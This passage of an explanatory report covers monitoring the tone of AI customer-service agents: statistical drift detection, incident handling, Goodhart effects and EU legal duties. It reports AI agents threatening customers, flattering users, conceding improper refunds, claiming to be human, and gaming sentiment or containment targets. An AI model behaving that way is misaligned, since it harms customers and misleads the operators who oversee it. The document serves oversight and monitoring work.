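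| 4 standard deviations | 2.0 days | 1.2 days |

The simpler rule detects a sudden, large jump faster, so it makes sense to run both. But false alarms add up across charts. An operator running 50 of these CUSUM charts, one for each type of request, would get a false alarm about every nine days.

After fixing a fault, the operator can restart the sum at half of *h* instead of 0. If the fix has failed, the chart will catch a shift of one standard deviation in 6.4 days on average instead of 10.4. The average wait for a false alarm falls only from 465 days to 430.

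### Messages in the same conversation

These calculations treat messages as independent, but messages in a conversation affect one another. An agent that has misunderstood a customer may keep making the same mistake, and it reads its earlier replies before writing each new one. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that monitoring should therefore treat an interaction as a connected sequence.

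Clustering makes daily totals more variable. For conversations of *m* messages, where the correlation between alerts in the same conversation is ρ, the variance is multiplied by:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With ten messages per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large and the standard deviation rises from 100 to 192. An operator that still assumed 100 would get a false alarm from the three-standard-deviation rule about once every eight or nine days, instead of once a year. The operator should calculate the standard deviation from its own past daily totals, which already include the clustering.

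Random samples have the same problem. Three hundred conversations of ten messages each are less informative than 3,000 messages from different conversations. If reviewers find no hostility in those 300 conversations, they can only conclude that it occurs in fewer than about 1% of conversations.

To get a valid confidence interval, the operator can draw whole conversations at random from its data, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the rate for each of thousands of such draws. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled whole scientific papers in this way because several of its comparisons came from the same paper.

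### What an average hides

An average tone score is even less sensitive to rare hostility than a count of alerts. Suppose the hypothetical agent's acceptable messages all score +2 on a scale from −5 to +5 and its hostile ones score −5. The daily average is 1.9993. If hostile messages triple, it falls to 1.9979. If the same update also makes the other messages 0.01 points warmer, the average rises to 2.0079, so the dashboard shows an improvement.

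A count of messages that score below zero would show the tripling. Pooling all topics can also hide a change. In Li's simulations, a single monitor covering all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, but separate monitors for each topic did.

### When the customers change

A delivery strike can raise the number of alerts even if the agent and the detector stay the same, because detectors tend to flag polite refusals. Suppose the hypothetical detector's false positive rate is 4% on refusals and 0.25% on everything else, and a strike increases refusals from 20% of messages to 30%. Leaving out the 100 hostile messages, the false alerts would be:

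| Type of message | False positive rate | Normal day | Strike day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4% | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Everything else | 0.25% | 2,000 | 1,750 |
| Total | 1% normally | 10,000 | 13,750 |

The strike adds 3,750 alerts, about 21 times as many as a tripling of hostility would. A chart of the total would raise an alarm at once, but the flagged rate within each type would stay level. AWS calls a change in what customers send "data drift" and warns that confusing it with a decline in the agent's output leads operators to fix the wrong thing.

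The Rogan–Gladen correction can't correct for this without separate error rates for each type. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the share of bad messages changes, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Here the strike has raised the overall false positive rate to 1.375%.

### When the detector changes

If an update raised the detector's false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%, it would add 1,000 alerts a day. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends rechecking a judge against human labels whenever its provider updates the model. That works only if the provider announces the update, so the operator also needs to rescore a reference set regularly. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) suggests that a CUSUM chart can track the results.

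Ordinary significance tests are a poor way to monitor for a change, because repeating them makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 79% chance of raising at least one when repeated on 30 independent days. Li simulated a common version that retests the judge after every new result, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a bet that the judge has changed. It starts with a stake of 1. After the judge rescores a message from the reference set, the software multiplies the stake by:

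1 + λ × *d*

Here *d* is how far the gap between the judge's score and the human label has moved from its original average, and λ is the size of the bet. If the judge hasn't changed, *d* averages zero and the stake doesn't tend to grow. The chance that the stake ever reaches 10 is at most 1 in 10, however often the operator checks. But if *d* were 0.1 every time and λ were 0.5, the stake would grow by 5% per message and pass 10 after 48 messages. Li runs such a bet for each score and each direction, and raises the limit to allow for the extra bets.

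Statisticians call tests like this "anytime-valid", because the operator can stop or continue at any point without raising the false alarm rate. *WATCH* (2025) uses a related method to monitor AI systems after release.

Li tested the method on a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 reference messages, and one of them rescored for every five live messages, it detected the change in all 60 runs, with a typical delay of 498 live messages. With 50 reference messages, and one rescored for every 20 live messages, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs. On a second dataset, of summaries, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs with 200 reference messages.

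A harsher judge is more troublesome because it lowers the live scores, which makes the agent look worse. Li made a judge stricter by changing its instructions, and allowed the software up to 300 more live messages before it attributed the lower scores to the agent. The software correctly attributed them to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the main dataset.

A reference set of this size could still miss a change that matters when hostility is rare. If it contained 200 acceptable messages, the hypothetical detector would flag about two of them both before and after the update, even though live alerts rose by 1,000 a day. Comparing the detector's exact scores instead of its flags would help.

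The operator can also keep a fixed set of, say, 100,000 ordinary messages and rescore them after every suspected update to the detector. The texts are the same, so any large change in the number of flags must come from the detector. People then need to label only the messages whose classification changed.

The labels can become outdated. If the operator decides that jokes are no longer acceptable, it has to relabel the reference set. Otherwise, a judge that follows the new standard will appear to have drifted.

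### DriftGuard's five monitors

Operators don't need to act on every change. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that some newer tests look only for harmful shifts, so that harmless ones don't trigger costly action. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a similar aim. The system moderates people's comments rather than an agent's replies, but it shows how several monitors can work together.

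DriftGuard compares a new batch of comments with an older one in five ways:

- **Global drift** compares the text of the two batches.
- **Identity-harm drift** measures changes in how common and how severe attacks on people's identity are.
- **Uncertainty drift** measures whether the toxicity classifier has become less sure of its verdicts.
- **Toxic-risk drift** measures changes in the average toxicity score and in the share of comments flagged.
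- **False-negative-risk drift** measures changes in the share of all comments that are toxic but missed.

To measure global drift, the software breaks the text into short runs of characters and calculates how often each occurs. It then calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance between the old frequencies, *P*, and the new ones, *Q*. If *M* is the average of the two, the distance is:

√(½ × Σ *P* log₂(*P* ÷ *M*) + ½ × Σ *Q* log₂(*Q* ÷ *M*))

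The distance is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the batches share no runs of characters. Suppose there are only two runs, split 50/50 in the old batch and 90/10 in the new one. *M* is then 70/30, the two sums are 0.126 and 0.168, and the distance is the square root of their average, √0.147, or about 0.38.

For uncertainty, the software converts each comment's toxicity score, *p*, into an entropy:

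−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A score of 0.5 gives the maximum of 1, and a score of 0.01 gives about 0.08.

DriftGuard updates its classifier if any measurement passes its threshold. Xin and colleagues tested it on newer comments from the Civil Comments dataset and on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers:

| Measurement | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
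|---|---|---|---|
| Global drift (distance) | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Identity attacks, share of comments | 0.005 | +0.033, **alarm** | No labels |
| Identity attacks, average score | 0.01 | +0.031, **alarm** | No labels |
| Uncertainty, average entropy | 0.03 | +0.007 | +0.219, **alarm** |
| Average toxicity score | 0.03 | −0.001 | +0.141, **alarm** |
| Toxic but missed, share of comments | 0.005 | +0.012, **alarm** | +0.131, **alarm** |

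The share of comments flagged also set off an alarm on DynaHate but not on Civil Comments.

Global drift stayed below its threshold in both tests, which supports the researchers' argument that one overall measure isn't enough. But the DynaHate result depends on the threshold they chose, since a threshold of 0.25 would have detected the change. Both tests also used data chosen because it differed from the old batch, so they don't show how often DriftGuard would raise a false alarm in a week with no real change.

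After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains the classifier on 800 recent comments, favouring those that it misclassified or that were hard to classify. Recall of toxic comments rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. Retraining on 800 random comments, half of them toxic, raised recall less, to 85.0% and 81.7%.

That comparison is doubtful because the published figures are inconsistent. The share of comments that are toxic but missed should equal the toxic share multiplied by (1 − recall). On Civil Comments, the figures for the original classifier and for DriftGuard's update both imply that half the test comments were toxic, but those for the random update imply a third. Either the tests used different comments or one of the numbers is wrong.

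DriftGuard's thresholds would not work for the hypothetical agent. If the agent's hostile messages tripled, the Jensen–Shannon distance would be only about 0.006, even if hostile and polite messages had no text in common. The threshold for missed messages is half a percentage point, which is 5,000 of the agent's messages a day, but the agent sends only 100 hostile ones. An operator could still use separate monitors, as DriftGuard does, but would have to set the thresholds from its own traffic.

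The monitor for missed messages also needs labels showing which messages were toxic. The experiments had those labels, but a company would have to wait for human reviewers to supply them. Xin and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as delayed reviews or disagreement between models, but did not test them. For the hypothetical agent, reviewers would struggle to find the hostile messages that the detector misses, because there are only 10 a day among nearly a million messages.

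## From an alert to a decision: company procedures and the law

Suppose a tone monitor flags message 8 of the invented parcel complaint, "Stop whining or I'll close this stupid claim." Someone has to check whether the alert is correct, help this customer and find out whether the agent is treating others the same way. A company can design most of this procedure as it likes. However, EU law regulates software that infers people's emotions more strictly than it regulates a rude chatbot, so the company can have heavier legal duties for the monitor than for the agent.

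### Deciding how serious an alert is

A company can rate an alert by how harmful the message is and how many customers may have received something similar:

| Level | Example (invented) | Response | Who can act without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One curt reply | Weekly review | Quality reviewer |
| Medium | One insult, or curt replies in many conversations | Review within an hour | Shift supervisor |
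| High | A threat or slur, or insults in many conversations | Review within minutes, at any hour | On-call manager |

Message 8 contains a threat, so it goes to the on-call manager. Software can set a provisional level, but a person should read the conversation before anyone changes the agent, because when hostility is rare, most alerts about it are false. AWS recommends automated investigation only for performance problems. This makes sense because software can find out why a reply was slow more reliably than it can tell a threat from a quoted threat.

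The reviewer then needs to find out how widespread the fault is. Searching the log for similar wording is a quick start, but it will miss insults phrased differently. Even if a random sample of 300 conversations contains no insults, an agent that handles 2,000 conversations an hour could still be insulting nearly 20 customers an hour.

Carter suggests setting targets for an agent's behaviour, as companies already do for system uptime. One of her examples is that fewer than 1 in 500 interactions should need a formal apology for something the AI did. An agent that handles 2,000 conversations an hour, day and night, could meet that target and still have more than 90 conversations a day that need an apology. A target rate makes sense for curt replies, but it is safer to investigate every confirmed threat or slur.

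### Helping the customer

If the monitor checks replies before they go out, it can block message 8. The customer still needs an answer, so the agent can either write a new reply, which the monitor also checks, or send a short stock reply. If the new reply also fails the check, a person should take over.

If the message has already gone out, the supervisor can join the chat, apologise and continue the claim. They should also check what the AI agent did, because it may have carried out its threat to close the claim. The human agent needs the transcript so the customer doesn't have to explain the damage again.

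Ending the chat is the worst of the immediate options because it punishes a customer for the agent's behaviour. It may be necessary at night, when nobody is available to take over. The closing message should then give a claim number and say when a person will get in touch.

If a busy operator automatically passed every alert to a person, false alarms would overwhelm its staff. The operator can instead block flagged replies automatically and pass on only the cases that a second check confirms.

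### Changing the agent or switching it off

Before changing the agent, the operator should rescore its reference set and run its fixed test questions to check whether the detector or the agent has changed. If only the detector has changed, rewriting the agent's instructions could make the agent worse.

Changing the prompt is usually the quickest fix, but it can have side effects, as Ng and colleagues found when they added examples to a complaint procedure. Whoever writes a new prompt should therefore run the full set of tests, and someone else should approve the result.

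Restoring an earlier model works if the model caused the fault and the supplier still offers the old version. It also takes time; OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day. The operator should restore the prompt and the agent's reference documents along with the model, because the old model may never have been tested with the new prompt.

Switching the agent off is the surest way to stop the harm, and DPD did this with its swearing chatbot. But somebody has to serve the customers. Suppose the agent with 2,000 conversations an hour insults 1% of customers, all of them asking for refunds, and its staff can handle 500 conversations an hour:

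| Decision (invented) | Customers insulted in the next three hours | Conversations passed to staff each hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wait three hours for approval | 60 | 0 |
| Switch off refund conversations only | 0 | 400 |
| Switch off the whole agent | 0 | 2,000 |

Switching the agent off only for refund requests stops the insults without overwhelming the staff. The operator can do this only if its engineers have built a separate switch for each type of request. Carter recommends deciding in advance when to turn off an agent, pause one queue or freeze updates. Freezing updates also helps the investigation, because a further change could hide the cause. If the fault appears only late in conversations, the operator could also limit the number of turns, as Microsoft did.

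The person with authority to switch the agent off should be on call whenever it is running. They shouldn't need permission from a manager whose bonus depends on how many chats the agent handles. Switching it back on can be slower and should require test results and a second person's agreement.

### What to obtain from the supplier

A company that rents its model depends on the supplier for some of these options, so it should settle the terms before it has an emergency. The contract should cover:

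- **Notice of updates**, including updates that keep the same model name and changes that the supplier considers improvements in style.
- **Fixed versions**, with a retirement date and enough overlap to run the old and new versions side by side.
- **Version labels** on every response, which the company can store in its log.
- **Known faults**, such as a tendency to copy the user's language.
- **An urgent contact** who can confirm whether other customers have the same problem.

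The notice has to arrive early enough for the company to test the new model. If testing an agent in five languages takes a week, two days' notice would force the company to choose between an untested model and no agent. Contracts for rented detectors need the same terms, because retraining can change a detector's scores. When Jigsaw retrained Perspective API without announcing it, the scores of thousands of prompts changed.

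EU law requires something similar only for high-risk systems, a legal category explained below. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider will receive. When one company turns another's product into a high-risk system, the original provider may also have to disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out that use.

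The buyer of an ordinary service agent has to negotiate these terms itself. A small company that lacks the bargaining power can instead choose a supplier that offers fixed versions and run its own test questions every day.

### The record and the new test

The record should show the alert, the reviewer's verdict, each action with its time, and who decided on it and why. It should also include false alarms, because they show which kinds of message the detector wrongly flags.

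The parcel complaint can then become a permanent test. The operator removes the customer's personal details, replays the conversation up to the customer's last message before the threat, and checks what the agent writes. One clean answer proves little, because a model can respond differently each time. If the agent still made a threat in 5% of replays, the chance of seeing none in 60 replays would be:

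0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

Sixty clean replays would therefore be reasonable evidence that the rate in this conversation is below 5%. They wouldn't show that the agent is safe in other disputes, so the operator should also write variations with different products and complaints. The operator could keep some of these from the person who writes the prompt, who might otherwise tailor it to the tested wording.

The company should also add message 8 to the detector's reference set. This would matter even more if the detector had missed the message and a customer had complained instead.

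### When a tone score becomes a target

Companies like to give their teams a number to improve, and the daily tone score is an obvious candidate. The risk is that the score will stop being a good measure once it becomes a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

This can happen even if nobody trains the agent on the score. A team that tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the happiest customers may end up with the prompt that makes the agent flatter them most or refuse them least. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had scored well with users, and Ng and colleagues found that aggressive customers already tend to make agents concede too much. A target based on customers' sentiment would reward both the flattery and the excessive concessions.

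Scoring tone together with correctness and resolution can reduce the problem. These invented results show how:

| Prompt | Customer sentiment (−1 to 1) | Correct answers | Problems solved | Refunds that broke policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.20 | 96% | 81% | 1% |
| Warm | 0.26 | 95% | 82% | 1% |
| Eager to please | 0.41 | 84% | 74% | 9% |

If the company chose by sentiment alone, it would pick the eager prompt. If it first requires at least 95% correct answers, 80% of problems solved and no more than 2% improper refunds, only the plain and warm prompts remain, and the warm one has better sentiment. Minimum standards are safer than a weighted average, which could let a very friendly tone make up for wrong answers.

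Carter recommends measures that fit this approach, including politeness, the share of problems solved at the first contact and how often the agent breaks policy. She also warns against tracking only "containment", the share of conversations that never reach a human. An AI agent could raise that figure by making people give up.

The combined approach has weaknesses too. An agent can solve more problems by approving every refund, and a company may wrongly count a customer who leaves in disgust as a solved case. Checking whether customers return with the same problem within a week helps reduce such miscounts. Measuring correctness also takes effort because someone has to compare the agent's answers with the actual policy.

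It also helps to score the agent's manner instead of the customer's mood. A polite refusal can then get full marks even if the customer is furious, so giving in doesn't raise the agent's score. The operator should keep a random sample of human reviews out of the target. If the official score rises while the reviewers see no improvement, somebody has probably found a way to raise the score without improving the service.

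### How the EU AI Act treats voice and text

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring the emotions or intentions of natural persons "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data comes from physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. Software that scores an AI agent's replies is not emotion recognition, because the agent is not a natural person, even if it speaks with a synthetic voice.

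The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include an example of high-risk emotion recognition in which call-centre software analyses the tone, pitch and volume of customers' voices to measure satisfaction or to decide when to pass an angry caller to a human agent. This applies whether or not the software can identify the caller, and a company can't avoid the rule by claiming to detect an "angry attitude" instead of anger.

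Inferring from a raised voice that a caller is angry counts as emotion recognition, but measuring loudness alone does not. The European Commission justifies the strict treatment of emotion recognition partly by the technology's limited reliability, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

Written messages generally fall outside the definition. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a law firm's summary of separate guidelines from 2025, cites software that infers emotions from written text as an example of a system the workplace ban doesn't cover. The exception depends on the software analysing the words themselves. The European Commission's draft treats typing patterns as biometric data in its examples of sorting people into categories, so a monitor that inferred frustration from a customer's typing patterns could lose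 the exception.

A transcript of a phone call is a less clear case. A sentiment scorer that receives only the transcript has no data on pitch or volume, so it resembles a scorer for written chat. But the words came from a voice recording, and the draft's call-centre example doesn't address this case. An operator that relies on transcripts should keep the audio out of the scoring system and document that separation.

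The European Union postponed the high-risk rules for emotion recognition from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The draft guidelines aren't binding and may still change. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

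However, since 2 August 2026, the deployer (the company using the system) has had to tell customers about emotion recognition. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this duty covers everyone exposed to the system, even if the software analyses recordings afterwards. A company that scores its calls overnight must therefore inform callers by the start of the call.

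A company could meet this duty with one sentence in the opening announcement. Relying instead on the exemption for older systems would be risky, even though its wording refers to the whole regulation and so might be read as removing this duty too.

### Human agents on the same calls

The Act bans using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban and the Act's other original bans took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a large company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

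The ban matters to operators of AI agents because many calls begin with the AI and end with a person. Software that scores everyone's voice would analyse a machine, a customer and an employee on the same recording, and each has a different legal status:

| What the software analyses to infer emotion or tone | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The AI agent's text or synthetic voice | Not emotion recognition |
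| The customer's written words | Not emotion recognition |
| The customer's voice | Notice required now, high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| The human agent's voice | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| The human agent's written words | Outside the ban, on the European Commission's reading |

CMS's examples of banned practices, taken from the guidelines, include a call centre tracking its employees' anger through webcams or voice recognition. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that the ban covers both physical and virtual workplaces, from recruitment to dismissal. The ban doesn't protect customers, because they aren't workers.

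The last row of the table is less certain than the others. The ban refers to inferring emotions and doesn't mention biometric data. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 25* explains that the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban only to systems that use such data. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the ban more broadly. A cautious company can assess whether a human agent's message is polite without inferring how the employee feels.

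The guidelines also allow emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the company doesn't share the results with HR, according to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. This exception is narrow and wouldn't cover a call centre that used the results to decide on promotions.

The simplest solution is to record each speaker on a separate channel and switch off voice-emotion scoring for the company's side when a person takes over from the AI. The operator should itself check this setting, because a product designed for another market may score everyone by default.

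### Telling customers that they are talking to AI

Since 2 August 2026, people in the EU must also be informed when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The 2026 amendments did not postpone this duty, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The European Commission's examples include customer-support and complaints chatbots. The Commission excludes simple automatic replies that don't use AI, and this exclusion may cover some older chatbots with fixed scripts.

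The duty falls on the provider, which is often the software supplier. A company that builds an agent, or has one built, and runs it under its own name is also a provider. A company that retrains a supplier's system and runs it under its own name can become the provider of the new version.

The notice must be clear and arrive by the first interaction. The European Commission considers these insufficient on their own:

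- a sentence in the terms and conditions;
- the word "assistant", which could describe a person;
- a general statement that the website uses AI;
- a distinctive sound at the start of a phone call.

One prominent notice is usually enough, but complaints handling and financial advice will probably need reminders. The agent must also disclose that it is AI when a customer asks. Callers reported that Woolworths' Olive claimed to be a real person. An operator can check for such claims by adding "Am I talking to a human?" to the fixed test questions it uses to monitor tone.

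A reply doesn't need the notice if a person has properly reviewed it and sent it as the customer's main contact. Having a supervisor who could step in isn't enough. A company should therefore make it clear to the customer when a flagged chat passes to a human agent, and again if the AI later takes over.

### Whether an ordinary chatbot needs post-market monitoring

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and to include a monitoring plan in their technical documentation. An agent that tracks parcels or explains a refund policy is not normally high-risk, so the Act doesn't require its operator to monitor its tone.

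Whether an agent is high-risk can depend on its task. A bank's agent that assesses customers' creditworthiness would probably be high-risk, while one that only gives the branch's opening hours would not. Voice-emotion software is also high-risk, so a company could eventually have formal duties to monitor that software but not its customer-service chatbot.

The AI Act's monitoring rules don't apply to most service chatbots, and NIST's risk framework is voluntary. Carter's guide is therefore too broad in stating that both require companies to monitor AI behaviour.

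These are the main dates after the 2026 amendments:

| Applies from | Duty or ban |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring employees' emotions |
| 27 July 2026 | Reworded duty to support staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Notices about AI agents and emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
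| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for emotion recognition |

The AI literacy duty now requires companies to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee any particular level of it. It would make sense to teach people who review tone alerts that an alert is not proof and that a customer's mood score is not a rating of the agent.

### Storing and scoring conversations

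The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, still applies alongside the AI Act. A scored service conversation usually still contains personal data, such as a name, an address or an order number. The operator therefore needs a legal basis for the monitoring, has to tell customers about it and may keep only the data it needs. The European Commission treats the AI notice as separate from these duties, so a company that tells customers they are talking to an AI must also tell them that it will store and grade the conversation.

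These rules affect how an operator designs its monitor. An operator that wants years of data to detect slow drift can usually keep daily counts by request type and model version and delete the transcripts much sooner. For the reference set, it can rewrite real messages with invented names and details. Removing only the names may not be enough, because an unusual story can identify a customer.

If an outside company's model judges the conversations, the operator is sharing personal data with that company. The operator needs a contract that limits what the supplier may do with the data, and should check whether the supplier intends to train models on the data. A customer who asks for a copy of their data may be entitled to the labels that describe them, such as "angry" or "abusive". If the software uses such a label to close an account automatically, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions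 may apply.

Even when a company monitors human agents without emotion recognition, a customer's mood score recorded next to an employee's name is also data about that employee. National employment law may give staff or their representatives a say in how the company uses that data.

Testing a detector for bias against a dialect can require sensitive information, such as customers' ethnic origin. The European Union now allows operators to use such data for this purpose in exceptional cases, for ordinary AI systems as well as high-risk ones. The test must be strictly necessary to address biases that could cause serious harm, such as unlawful discrimination, and the operator must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The operator must also show that artificial or anonymous data wouldn't work, so it should start with invented sentence pairs, like the ones Ghimire used, before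 collecting anything about real customers.

The GDPR itself may change. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that a separate proposal to amend it still had to go through the EU's legislative process.

### Responsibility for an agent's statements

A company can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers, even where no law specifically regulates chatbots. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to look for a flight after a grandmother's death. The site's chatbot said customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after their ticket was issued. The same reply linked to a page with the real policy, which didn't allow applications after travel.

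Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

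The ruling concerned a false statement, not rudeness, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. A customer who was insulted but lost nothing would find it much harder to make a case like Moffatt's. But if an agent threatened to close a valid claim, the company would struggle to avoid responsibility by blaming the software, especially if the customer gave up the claim as a result.

The case is also a good argument against monitoring tone alone. The reported answer wasn't rude, so a tone monitor would have passed it, but checking its accuracy against the airline's policy page could have caught the error.

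### Voluntary guidance and evidence of practice

NIST's guidance on monitoring is voluntary, and its 2026 report, based on three workshops with practitioners and a literature review, describes unsolved problems more than it gives instructions. *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve*, a summary by the vendor RadarFirst, lists the report's six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Tone has no category of its own. A rude reply could be a fault in how the agent functions, but its effect on the customer belongs under human factors, so a company that gives each category to a different team should decide who is responsible for tone.

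iason, a consultancy, notes that the difficulties in the report include detecting drift, collecting reliable human-checked data and combining logs from separate systems. Rao and colleagues also record practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods, which suggests that many companies are still working out their own.

NIST's older AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, is more practical about who should act. It recommends post-release monitoring plans that cover user feedback, incident response and changes to the system, and giving named people responsibility for overriding or deactivating a system that doesn't perform as intended. An operator could use these recommendations as a checklist for its on-call procedure.

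The European Commission has not yet published its guidance on post-market monitoring plans, which the European Union requires by 2 September 2027, along with a voluntary template. Both are for providers of high-risk systems, but the operator of an ordinary agent could also use the template.

There is little evidence of how many companies monitor their agents' tone and act on what they find. The closest is 2025 research by the consultancy PwC. According to Carter, it found that only a small fraction of companies felt "very effective" at monitoring AI risk or keeping an inventory of their AI systems. Carter gives no percentage and doesn't identify who paid for the research. PwC sells advice on managing AI risk, so it has a commercial interest in finding that companies need help. The research also covers AI risk in general and relies on companies' opinions of themselves. A company could feel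 effective because its monitor rarely raises an alert, which might mean that its agent is polite or that the monitor is missing rude replies.
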